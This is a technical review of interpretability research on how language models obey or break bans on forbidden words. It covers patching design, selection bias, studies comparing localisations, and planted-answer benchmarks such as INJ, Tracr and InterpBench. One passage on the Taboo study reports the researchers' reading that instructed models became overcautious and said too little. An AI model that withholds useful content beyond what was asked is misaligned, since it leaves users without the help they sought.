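Prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens, with the changed word in the same place. Patching usually copies a vector from one position to the same position in the other run. If one word takes one token and its replacement takes two, every later token shifts, and the copied vectors land on the wrong words. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the more general reason that the researcher can attribute a change in output to the altered information if format and length stay the same. Han and colleagues discard pairs of unequal length. Mueller and colleagues use only names that are a single token in every model they test.

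This is why the table contrasts "You may not say" with "You may now say". Most tokenisers should give the two instructions the same length, though a researcher should check. But "now" makes the sentence a permission, which might make the model slightly more likely to produce the permitted text. Leaving out the instruction instead makes the prompt one sentence shorter. Patching only at the final position avoids the alignment problem, but the prompts still differ in length. A neutral sentence can make up the difference, although it adds content of its own.

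Chat models also need their own chat template, the special markers that separate the system message, the user's text and the reply. They learned to follow instructions in that format during training. Without it, a model may treat the prompt as a document to continue, and a researcher could study a weaker form of the behaviour or none at all. The template also determines where the reply begins. Rana used the template of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both conditions and measured at the first token of the reply.

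Another easy mistake is to measure only one spelling. Tokenisers usually assign different tokens to "California" with and without a leading space, and different ones again to "california" and "CALIFORNIA". If a ban makes the model switch from one form to another, measuring a single token will show suppression even though the model still says the word. Rana considered the word as given, in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, each with and without a leading space. Rana multiplied the probability of each version by the probability that the word ends there, which excludes longer words that begin the same way, and added up the results. The log-odds can then be calculated from this total.

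Researchers should word the instruction in several ways, or they may mistake components that respond to a phrase such as "may not" for components that enforce bans in general. Mueller and colleagues use 43 sentence templates for the indirect-object task and six for arithmetic. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) gives a good example of a follow-up test. Kadu and colleagues found that one head's effect in GPT-2 Small depends little on another head earlier in the circuit. They then announced their criteria before repeating the test on 24 new prompts in eight templates, and the result met those criteria in all eight.

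The words in the prompts should also differ between discovery and testing. The strongest suppressor in Llama-2 attended especially strongly to "California", so a researcher who used only that word could easily mistake a response to "California" for a response to bans in general. Mueller and colleagues divide their names, objects, places and templates into separate groups for discovery and testing. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied errors with parentheses, kept the three-digit numbers in its test prompts out of the additional prompts it sampled for discovery. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states as a control, since a patch that should do nothing may still disturb the model.

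Different results for different sets of words don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Their 75 searches found different circuits for common and rare tokens, and the circuits for rare tokens tended to be larger. But repeated searches with equally common tokens also found different circuits, and connections found with one set of tokens generally worked for the others. In every model but the smallest, a core shared across most token sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If one researcher excluded common words and another excluded rare ones, they could therefore report different circuits for the same mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other researcher's words would help show whether they had.

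The answers should also be equally likely before the ban. A word with a baseline probability of 0.95 needs much more suppression than one with 0.20, so comparing the two may show how the model handles confident answers instead of how it handles bans. In Rana's data, the forbidden word had an average baseline probability of 0.80 when the model broke the ban and 0.39 when it followed it. Rana therefore spread the prompts as evenly as possible over five bands of baseline probability and compared successes with failures within each band.

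The other forbidden word also needs to be chosen carefully. "Florida" is a poor answer to the bridge question, so forbidding it should have little direct effect. Forbidding "San Francisco" instead would remove a competing answer and might make "California" more likely, which would make the ban on "California" look more effective than it is.

### The price of keeping only prompts that work

Researchers usually discard prompts that the model gets wrong. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Small scored 0.92 on the indirect-object task but 0.00 on addition, so an "addition circuit" found in it would not mean much. *Failure by Interference* removed prompts on which the model predicted the wrong token. Han and colleagues kept only problems for which the model answered both versions correctly. They also required a model to answer both versions correctly on at least 60% of a task's problems,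 where chance would give 25%.

This rule introduces a selection bias. Suppose a ban works on 60 of 100 questions, and a researcher keeps only those 60. Every component on the resulting list was found in cases where the ban worked, so the researcher can't tell whether it behaves differently when the ban fails. Attention to the forbidden word, for example, looks like a cause of obedience when only successes are examined, but a comparison with failures showed that it was about as common in both.

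The bias also inflates the measured effect. Some facts probably passed Wang and colleagues' 100-fold threshold because the wording happened to suit them, and they would show a smaller effect with another wording. Comparing models is also a problem if each has its own filtered set, since a weak model's set may contain only the easiest questions while a strong model's contains nearly all of them.

Even after the failures are added back, they will show weaker suppression partly by definition, as Rana acknowledges. Rana counts a prompt as a failure when the model's most likely answer under the ban contains the forbidden word, so that word must still have a high probability.

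A better filter checks that each question has a clear answer, regardless of whether the model obeys the ban. Rana had another language model answer each question without seeing the intended word, and accepted the question only if the answer matched that word. This kept cases in which Qwen was unlikely to give the intended word or later broke the ban. If a study needs to select successes, it should report how many prompts it discarded and test the final list of components on those prompts too.

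### Replacing a word or adding noise

All the pairs so far replace words with other words. In 2022, researchers studying factual recall introduced a method that instead creates the comparison case by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the important words. It needs no second prompt, so it is easy to apply to any sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors.

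One comparison of noise and word replacement tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. With noise, patching the MLP layers produced a clear peak around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls the fact. With word replacement, the peak was far less distinct. Across the settings tested, the noise peaks were two to five times as high. In the indirect-object task, the two methods also identified different sets of heads.

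Part of the reason seems to be that noise gives the model input unlike anything it saw in training. The heads that copy the right name normally gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. After word replacement, they attended to the other name instead, in the usual way. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the outputs of the heads that guide this attention fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made one head that normally helps with the task appear to harm it.

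Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not claim that results from noise were illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. They recommended word replacement, with noise as a fallback when no comparable word exists or the tokens can't be aligned.

Later guidance also favours altered prompts. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because the model can sometimes still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. Mueller and colleagues based their 2025 benchmark on altered prompts, citing the argument that components then take only values they would have in normal use. In 2026, Han and colleagues preferred altered prompts to setting neurons to zero for the same reason. They got similar results with zeros and averages, so the choice doesn't always change the conclusion.

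Adding noise to a forbidden word such as "California" leaves the model with a ban on an unreadable word, which is different from both banning another word and having no ban. Noise also can't turn a forbidden word into one that the prompt merely mentions, so it can't provide the comparison needed to tell the two heads apart.

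## Do later studies of forbidden words agree on where suppression happens?

Wang and colleagues traced the effect of a ban in Llama-2 to 35 components, most of them attention heads. Researchers who later asked similar questions identified the last six layers of one model, the early and middle heads of another, and, in two studies of the word "not", components that mostly promote a different answer. These locations conflict mostly because the researchers used different models, compared different prompts and measured different quantities.

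### When bans fail

Wang's team kept only facts for which the ban had a strong effect. Rana studied why bans fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27). Rana used 2,500 questions, each with one obvious answer, such as "beans" for the idiom "Spill the ...". The model answered each question 16 times under a ban on that answer, for a total of 40,000 samples.

The main variable is semantic pressure, the total probability of the word's written forms when the word is not forbidden. The violation rate rose from 5% in the lowest pressure band to 44% in the highest.

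Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found much the same relation in a different task. They added a negation to questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", so that "Madrid" became wrong and any other city was correct. Eight recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of the cases they had first answered correctly. Across the six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident. Researchers therefore agree fairly well on when suppression fails, but much less on where it happens.

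### Three measurements of the late layers

Rana began with the logit lens. The probability of the forbidden word stayed close to zero for most of the network and rose between layers 22 and 27. The late layers are therefore an obvious place to look, but the lens shows only when a word becomes readable through the final unembedding. It would show nothing at an early layer that weakened the forbidden word by interfering with recall of the fact.

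Direct logit attribution showed that the MLP layers raised the logit of the forbidden word by 12.4 when the ban failed and by 9.7 when it worked. Attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and by 1.2 in successes. If the other logits stay the same, the extra 2.7 from the MLPs in failures multiplies the odds of the forbidden word by about 15, while the 0.4 reduction in attention's suppression multiplies them by only 1.5.

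The late MLPs may not cause the failures. The forbidden word is also the right answer, so unless the two groups have the same pressure, some of the gap between them will reflect how well the model knew the answers. Attribution also credits each block with what it writes, regardless of what caused the write. If attention passes information about the ban to an MLP, and the MLP then pushes the word less, attribution assigns the reduction to the MLP.

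Patching tests more directly what the ban changes. Rana copied activations from the run without the ban into the run with it, using the whole residual stream in one experiment and only the attention output in another. The two experiments test different things, because the residual stream contains everything the model has added so far. Replacing it at the last position after layer 27 must restore the baseline output, since only the final rescaling and the unembedding remain. If a patch at layer 24 brings the forbidden word back, the effect of the ban had reached that position by layer 24, but any earlier layer could have brought it there.

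Replacing only one layer's attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream in place and tests what that layer's attention adds. This is a better way to find the layer that introduces the ban, but it can miss a mechanism shared across layers. If heads in six layers each contribute a sixth of the suppression, patching any one layer will have a small effect. Attention may therefore matter even if patching it has a weak effect and patching the residual stream has a strong one.

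### The base-rate test

A popular explanation for failed bans is that naming a word primes the model to say it. Attention patterns seem to support this, since in 90% of the failures Rana examined, the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not".

The same was true of 93% of the successes. The pattern is common because models nearly always read the instruction this way, and it says nothing about whether a ban will fail. Suppose that 44% of bans fail. A researcher who sees the pattern should revise that estimate to

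(0.44 × 0.90) / (0.44 × 0.90 + 0.56 × 0.93) ≈ 0.43

which is a change of less than one percentage point, and in the direction of success. In the Bayesian terms that Wang's team used, the log Bayes factor is log(0.90/0.93), or about −0.03.

The heads involved may still contribute to the failures. A model has to read a forbidden word to avoid it, so a head could attend to the word equally often whether the ban fails or holds. The head's output could still differ between the two cases, or the MLPs could counteract it more strongly in one of them. A researcher would have to block the attention and see whether bans fail more or less often. The base-rate test only shows that a head's role can't be inferred from its attention alone. The same test applies to any localisation based on failures, because a component that is active in nearly all failures may be just as active when the model succeeds.

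### What the first version got wrong

Rana published the study in January 2026 and revised it later that year. The first version had several faults, each of which could lead a researcher to look in the wrong part of a model.

The priming claim came from ignoring the base rate. The first version classed 87.5% of failures as priming, largely because of the attention pattern, and concluded that naming the word was the main risk. But in its own averages for the highest pressure band, attention to the forbidden word exceeded attention to "do not" by nearly as much in successes (0.058) as in failures (0.064). Anyone looking for the cause of failure would have ended up studying heads that attended to the instruction in much the same way when the ban worked.

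The original definition of pressure counted some outcomes twice. It added the probability of "Paris" to the probability of "Paris" followed by a full stop, although the first already includes the second. In an example about Brazil's currency, the ban supposedly lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92 and left it at 0.82, which would require an impossible starting probability of 1.74. Double counting can produce such a figure. It also puts questions into the wrong pressure bands, so a component that responds to confident answers in general may appear to respond to failed bans.

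The first version measured the contributions of attention and MLPs in probabilities, and at layer 27 attention seemed to suppress the word more strongly in failures (−0.13) than in successes (−0.05). The later figures, measured in logits, show stronger suppression in successes. The change of scale is a likely reason, though the figures may not cover the same layers. Suppressing a word that is already unlikely, as it was in the successes, barely changes its probability. A researcher using the first figures could have concluded that the heads suppress the word most strongly when the ban fails, and looked for the fault elsewhere.

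The patching results had a more serious problem. The first version reported that copying baseline activations into layers 0 to 22 made the forbidden word less likely, while copying them into layers 24 to 27 made it more likely. It used the change of sign at layer 23 as causal evidence that the late layers drive violations. But patching after the last layer has to restore the baseline probability, which was at least 0.8 for these questions. Since Qwen broke the ban in about 46% of samples at that level of pressure, the average probability should have risen by roughly 0.33 or more. The reported rise was at most 0.07. The sharp crossover therefore probably came from a fault in the procedure, which could have been found by checking the last layer, where the right result is known.

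### Why a readable concept may not be in use

Ramnauth and Scassellati instead asked whether a forbidden concept remains inside the model. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, using 17 concepts and 136 opening prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment". They presented each prompt alone, with an instruction to include the concept, or with an instruction to avoid it. Other versions forbade either a description of the concept or something unrelated, such as flowers.

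The probes easily recovered the concept while the text avoided it. At the last position of the text, the average probe score in layer 3 was 0.67 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.39 when the concept was absent. The difference then shrank in deeper layers. (The text avoided the concept partly by selection. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named it, which probably explains why 33 of the 408 outputs are missing from this condition and why the rest have a violation rate of exactly zero.)

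Probes applied to the tokens that name the concept were only detecting the words "white bear" in the prompt. Their score was already 0.80 at layer 0, before any head or MLP had run, and it was identical when the prompt told the model to include the concept. When the prompt described the forbidden concept instead of naming it, the probes still found it, with an average score of 0.55 against 0.14 when the concept was absent. But an instruction about a large white mammal of the Arctic conveys the concept almost as well as its name does.

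Even a less trivial probing success would not show whether the encoded concept affects the output. Suppose one direction in the residual stream encodes "white bear" at the position where the model chooses its next word, and a probe can read it perfectly. If no later head or MLP responds to that direction, erasing it will not change the output. If the suppressing heads do respond to it, erasing it should stop the suppression, and the model should start to mention bears. The probe gives the same score in both cases, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave open whether the concept helps the model obey or is just there.

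Their attention results are closer to a localisation, but weaker than they first appear. Head 4 in layer 14 attended more to the concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt required it or forbade something unrelated. Averaged over all heads, though, attention to the concept did not differ significantly between forbidding it and forbidding something unrelated (0.0104 against 0.0095 of the attention, p = 0.55). With only seven pairs, this comparison could easily have missed an increase of a third.

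Seven pairs are also few for picking out single heads. Head 4 in layer 14 ranked first in the comparison with unrelated bans, with a p-value of 0.0057, but about six of the model's 1,024 heads would reach that level by chance. The evidence for it is stronger in the comparison with required words, which had 129 pairs and where it again ranked first, so it is a reasonable candidate for ablation.

The behavioural result also depends on the comparison. Texts written under a ban were slightly more similar to the forbidden concept than texts written with no instruction, a difference Ramnauth and Scassellati call leakage. But they were less similar to it, by almost the same amount, than texts written under an unrelated ban. If any ban changes how the model writes, the unrelated ban is the fairer baseline, and compared with it, the instruction moved the text away from the concept.

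### Early suppression and later amplification

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured how likely the word was. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they also disabled the attention heads one at a time. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the forbidden word, but the strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13. The strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. Single heads changed the word's logit by as much as 4. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the increase in the word's probability after the ban, which the team call rebound.

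The apparent conflict between these figures and Rana's late layers may come from the difference in methods. Ablating a head lets all the later layers respond, so an early head can have a large effect through the heads that depend on it. Its own output may not be readable as a word, in which case the logit lens would show nothing until much later layers. First-order patching would also miss such a head.

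Some of the amplifying heads may be ordinary copying heads that would behave the same way if the prompt merely mentioned the word. Mann and colleagues calculated rebound by comparing the word's probability with its average after the longest stretches of added text. A word that has just appeared in a prompt is more likely to appear again whether or not the prompt forbids it, and this effect could fade with distance. Their neutral prompts don't separate this effect from the effect of the ban, because leaving out the instruction removes both the mention and the ban. The team also tested no MLP layers, so their results cannot support or contradict a claim that MLPs promote the forbidden word.

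### Avoiding an answer the prompt never names

The word "not" can also make a model avoid an answer that the prompt doesn't name. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and considered two ways a model might handle them. It could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it could first build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals directly.

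In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both models constructed a representation of the negated meaning and suppressed the original concept, but construction was more prominent. When "not" negates "amphibian", for example, attention moves information from "not" to the position of "amphibian", and middle layers then carry the combined meaning to the end of the sentence. In more than 80% of the examples, the output of these attention layers promoted words related to the negated meaning. The same layers also suppressed the original concept, but less strongly.

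Yoon and colleagues also describe suppression as split between different parts of the model. In Gemma 3 12B, the effect of "not" first reaches words that specify the type of answer needed, such as "the capital of", then reaches the last position in the middle layers. Subtracting a single direction at that position restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In later layers, heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" weaken, other heads strengthen the category "city", and certain MLP neurons promote a particular alternative such as "Paris".

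The team compared the selected heads and neurons with matched random components, a control that many localisations lack. Restoring the selected components to their values from the ordinary question changed the preference between the two answers more than restoring the random ones did. However, the team analysed only cases in which the model had switched to a suitable answer, so the same components may behave differently in failures. A later comparison of successes with failures suggested that suppression is often too weak for an answer the model strongly supports.

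As the weakened retrieval heads show, "suppression" can mean either pushing a word down or promoting it less. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "California" when the prompt forbids "Florida" but only 1 when it forbids "California", while another adds nothing in the first case and subtracts 2 in the second. If the rest of the calculation stays fixed, first-order patching gives both heads about −2, although only the second pushes the word down. Wang's team found active suppressors among their leading heads by examining what the heads write, since the ranking alone could not have distinguished them from weakened promoters.

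Neither "Madrid" nor "frog" appears in these negated prompts, so a head that makes whatever word it attends to less likely has nothing to act on. The two studies of negation were therefore unlikely to find the kind of head that stood out in Llama-2, even if the models they examined have many such heads.

### Three ways of forbidding a word

The Taboo study, *Don't Say It!*, used 194 Italian cards, each with a word to describe and a list of words the description must not contain. With no ban, Gemma 3 4B happened to produce a valid description for 34.0% of the cards. The table shows the results for different ways of imposing the ban.

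| Method | Where the ban acts | Valid descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | In the prompt | 91.2% |
| Blocked tokens, chosen in advance | In the software that picks the next token | 98.5% |
| Blocked words, checked during writing | In the software that picks the next token | 96.4% |
| Altered representation | In the residual stream after layer 29 of 34 | 55.7% |

For the last method, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. For each word on the card, they gave the model the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by that word, and chose the feature that responded most strongly. They averaged the vectors of the chosen features and steered the residual stream away from that average while the model wrote its description from a prompt that did not mention the forbidden words.

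So a feature that reliably responds to a word gave poor control over whether the model said it. This intervention again shows the difference between finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it. Obedience to an ordinary ban could still depend on layer 29. A feature that responds when the model reads "wood" may differ from whatever makes it write "wood", and averaging several features may weaken each of them. The prompt also contained no instruction, so the experiment didn't test the model's own mechanism for obeying bans.

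Some of the apparent success behind even the 55.7% figure may come from disrupting the model's Italian. Under this intervention, 44.8% of the descriptions that people saw in the guessing study contained a switch to another language, most often English, French or Spanish, compared with 6.3% when software blocked the tokens. An English description is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word, so checking only for the forbidden word would not reveal this disruption.

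The methods also affected how useful the descriptions were. People guessed the right word from 38% of descriptions written with blocked words, 31% with the altered representation and 23% under an instruction. The researchers interpret this as instructed models becoming overcautious and saying too little. If so, an instruction changes more than the probability of the listed words, and some of the components that respond to it will be unrelated to suppressing a particular word.

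A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, obeyed the instruction on 97.4% of cards when it wrote out its reasoning first and on 72.2% when it did not. A model that reasons first can check the forbidden list in its written reasoning, so part of the suppression can happen before the final answer begins. Patching only the first token of that answer would miss this part. But the researchers applied a repetition penalty only in the reasoning condition. Common versions of this penalty lower the probability of every token that has already appeared, including those in the prompt, so the penalty may have helped to suppress the forbidden words.

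### Which disagreements are real

The studies that looked inside the models differ in almost every column of this table.

| Study | Model | Comparison | Measurement | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Right answer forbidden, or wrong answer forbidden | Direct effect of each component | 28 heads and 7 MLP layers |
| Rana | Qwen2.5 7B | Ban fails, or ban works | Logit lens and attribution | Layers 22 to 27, with a strong MLP push |
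| Mann and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Head active, or head disabled | Total effect of each head | Early and middle heads |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Llama 3.1 8B | Concept forbidden, required or absent | Probes and attention weights | Early layers and a few middle heads |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Question with or without "not" | Patching and attribution | Middle layers, then later heads and neurons |
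| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Statement with or without "not" | Patching and blocked attention | Middle attention layers |

Findings that locate suppression in attention heads are mostly compatible with findings that locate it in MLPs. Only attention can carry information about a ban from the instruction to the position where the answer begins, so heads must take part in every ban that works, even if an MLP responding to them finally suppresses the word.

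The comparisons also treat constant contributions differently. If an MLP adds 10 to the logit of "California" whichever state the prompt forbids, it scores zero in Wang's ranking but counts in full in Rana's attribution. Wang's team were looking for what the ban changes, while Rana's attribution also includes the existing support for the forbidden word that suppression must outweigh. A model could easily have both a few dozen components that respond to the ban and a much larger MLP contribution that hardly responds.

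The role of attention in the late layers is harder to reconcile. In Qwen, attention on balance lowered the forbidden word. Zhou and colleagues found that late attention raised the wrong answer, such as "frog" for an animal that is not an amphibian. When they stopped the late heads from reading earlier words, Llama-3.1 preferred the right answer of two in 67.8% of cases instead of 50.5%. Qwen2.5 improved too, from 57.6% to 65.4%, so a difference between model families does not explain the change of sign. (They report the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat too large.)

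One explanation is that late attention heads make words in the prompt less likely and words associated with them more likely. The instruction not to say "Paris" contains the word "Paris", whereas "frog" is only associated with "amphibian". The copy-suppression heads described by McDougall and colleagues would fit the first half of this explanation. A researcher could test it by describing the forbidden word to Qwen instead of naming it, then checking whether late attention still makes the word less likely.

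It is also unclear whether models differ in how they obey a ban. Wang's team compared three sizes of Llama-2, and Yoon and colleagues examined negation in four models from three families, but the studies that rank components for named forbidden words each used a single model family, and their prompts differed. A useful start would be to run first-order patching on Qwen with Wang's original pairs. This would show whether Qwen and Llama-2 give the same ranking, but not whether that ranking is right. That limitation is one reason researchers have turned to models they train to hide a word.

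## Can the right answer be planted in the model beforehand?

Researchers can plant an answer in a model in several ways, and how much they know depends on what they plant. If they train a chosen set of weights to store a sentence, they know where the new information is, but not how the model retrieves it. If they build a whole circuit, they know every component and connection in it. If they train a model to hide a word, they know the behaviour and the word, but not which components hide it.

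### Storing a sentence in chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a test called INJ, short for injection. It relies on the second matrix of each MLP layer. The layer's output is a weighted sum of that matrix's columns:

o = h_1·v_1 + h_2·v_2 + …

Here h_i is the activation of neuron i, and v_i is neuron i's column. Training v_i changes what neuron i writes to the residual stream, so finding the trained columns means finding their neurons.

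The test starts with one of 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The training data of the models predates 2021, so none of them has memorised the sentence. Chang's team draw 0.1% or 1% of the columns at random from all the layers, freeze every other weight, and train the drawn columns until the model reproduces the sentence almost perfectly. A localisation method then receives the model and the sentence and selects a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer. Its recall is

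recall = trained neurons it selected / all trained neurons

The team repeat this with a fresh copy of the model and a new random draw for each sentence, and average the results.

GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all, so 0.1% is about 307. Someone who picked 307 at random would get fewer than one right on average. The best method got 47.5%, or about 146.

Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

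- Zero-out removes each neuron in turn and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Activations multiplies the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its column.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients between an activation of zero and the real one.
- Slimming learns a mask that keeps the sentence predictable with as few neurons as possible.
- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, whereas Slimming leaves many of them in between.

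The table gives the recall, in per cent, for a model with 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models.

| Method | 0.1% trained, 0.1% selected | 0.1% trained, 0.5% selected | 1% trained, 1% selected | 1% trained, 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5 | 86.7 | 34.3 | 72.1 |
| Slimming | 48.3 | 73.9 | 37.0 | 61.5 |
| Activations | 21.6 | 52.5 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
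| Integrated gradients | 18.0 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 23.9 |
| Zero-out | 16.5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 21.4 |
| Chance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Every method beat chance by a wide margin, and the two learned masks did best in all four models tested. The team attributes this to the masks being learned over many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron separately. The high recall figures in the second column can mislead, because a method that selects five times as many neurons as the team trained can reach a recall of 86.7% with only about 17% of its selections correct.

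Chang and colleagues rank Activations last overall, but in this model it did better than integrated gradients and zero-out in three of the four columns. In the smallest GPT-2 it did far worse than both. The ranking of the weaker methods therefore seems to depend on the model.

The team acknowledge that the answer key is flawed because some of the trained columns may contribute nothing. This could happen when h_i stays close to zero throughout the sentence, since column v_i then has almost no effect on the output, whatever training did to it. A method that leaves out neuron i would be correct, but its recall would still fall. The results fit this explanation, because recall was higher when the team trained fewer columns and the model presumably had to use a larger share of them.

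The test setup also helped the methods. The team drew the columns evenly from the whole model and required each method to select the same number of neurons in every layer, which matched the draw. Recall fell when the methods could choose freely across layers. Someone looking for a natural behaviour would not know in advance how it is spread over the layers.

### Removing the neurons behind a memorised text

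A companion test, DEL (for deletion), uses texts that models memorised during their original training, such as lists of presidents, poems, software licences and postal addresses. Nobody knows where the models store these texts, so Chang and colleagues remove the neurons that a method selects and count how many tokens of the text the model still gets right. They also check the other memorised texts, which the model should still be able to reproduce.

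| Method (Pythia 6.9B, 0.5% of neurons removed per layer) | Loss of accuracy on the chosen text | Loss on the other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activations | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random neurons | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The methods that erased the most also did the most damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, the damage tended to affect similar text. Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one address also harmed the model's recall of other addresses, and removing those for a poem could harm its recall of passages from Shakespeare or the Bible.

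Either Hard Concrete picks the wrong neurons, or the model uses some of the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them. INJ can't show which explanation is right, because each copy of the model has only one planted sentence. Planting two addresses in separate sets of columns would help, because any failure to tell them apart would then be the method's fault, at least for those columns.

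Zero-out scores a neuron by removing it, which is what DEL does to the selected set, yet Zero-out did not perform best. This is probably because the effects of removing neurons one at a time don't sum to the effect of removing them together. If two neurons can each supply the same word, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores, but removing both loses the word. A ranking of single attention heads in a forbidden-word task could likewise miss heads that can substitute for each other.

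### Compiling a program into a transformer

INJ gives the location of some information, but not the way the model uses it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) went further by introducing a compiler that translates a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without any training.

The programs use a language called RASP, whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some work on each position separately, like an MLP. Others select certain positions and average the values found there, like an attention head. One of the example programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it works as follows:

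is_x = 1, 0, 0, 1

fraction so far = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2

Tracr turns such a program into a model in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations, showing which depend on which.
2. It works out every value that each operation could produce.
3. It converts each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-made parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
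5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction. A single MLP calculates is_x, and a single attention head then does the averaging. The architecture requires attention and MLP layers to come in pairs, so the model also has an attention block at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. A localisation method that selects either of these idle blocks is wrong. Nobody could be as sure that a method was wrong to select a particular head in Llama-2.

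However, compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream, while trained models seem to pack many features into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting model still worked with six dimensions instead of 14.

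A second model, which sorts numbers, still sorted almost perfectly after compression, but its activations no longer matched those of the compiled version. The compiled version used a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to have encoded the position as a single quantity. Checking the outputs alone would not have revealed that the method had changed somewhat and that the program was no longer an exact answer key.

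### Training a more natural model around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem in *INTERPBENCH* by making the circuit part of the training objective. Their collection has 85 small transformers based on Tracr programs and one that follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of predicting who is given an object such as a book.

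For each program, the team start with the compiled model and a new transformer with more attention heads. They assign each working part of the compiled model to a component of the new one, choosing heads at random within the right layer and leaving the rest unassigned. They then train the new model to do three things at once: give the right outputs, respond to patching in its assigned components as the compiled model does, and not respond to patching anywhere else.

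Two measures record whether the training succeeded. Both use interchange interventions, which is another name for activation patching between two inputs.

- Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of tests in which patching an assigned component makes the new model give the same output as the compiled model under the corresponding patch.
- Strict interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of tests in which patching an unassigned component leaves the new model's output unchanged.

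In the letter-counting program, the right output for "acca" is 0, 0, 0, 0 because the input contains no "x". If a researcher replaces is_x with its values from "xacx", the compiled model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 instead. The new model passes the first test if patching its own assigned MLP gives the same output. It passes the strict test if patching one of the spare heads still gives 0, 0, 0, 0.

Gupta's team showed that the strict test is necessary. An earlier training method used only the first test and produced models whose unassigned components still affected the output. If a localisation method had correctly found those components, the answer key would have counted them as errors. The team trained the 16 main models until they scored 100% on both tests on held-out inputs.

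Even so, the planted circuit is a valid answer only for certain interventions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their average values, only those in the circuit mattered. When they set components to zero, some outside the circuit mattered too. This can happen because training swaps a component's value only for other values that occur in the task. If a head outside the circuit always adds the same constant, these swaps don't change its output, and later layers may come to depend on that constant, which zeroing removes. They say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true, but also note that many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable.

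### What the known circuits showed about existing methods

The team ran five methods on the 16 main models and measured how reliably each ranked the circuit's connections above all the others. The best two were the automatic search by Conmy and colleagues, which tests connections by patching them, and the version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points. The difference between them was not statistically significant. Learned masks over connections did almost as well, and ordinary attribution patching did poorly.

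The automatic search also clearly beat learned masks over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). If one score were drawn at random from each method, the search's score would be higher about 74% of the time. Conmy's team had found no clear difference between the two methods when they scored them against circuits that people had worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues see this as an advantage of planting the circuit, because errors in a hand-made answer key can hide a real difference between methods.

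However, the way they planted the circuits may have affected the ranking. The gradients in their models were very small, possibly because the team had trained the models to 100% accuracy. Attribution patching and learned masks depend on gradients, while the automatic search does not, so those two methods could score badly here because of a property that a naturally trained model might not have. Averaging the gradients over several points seems to avoid the problem.

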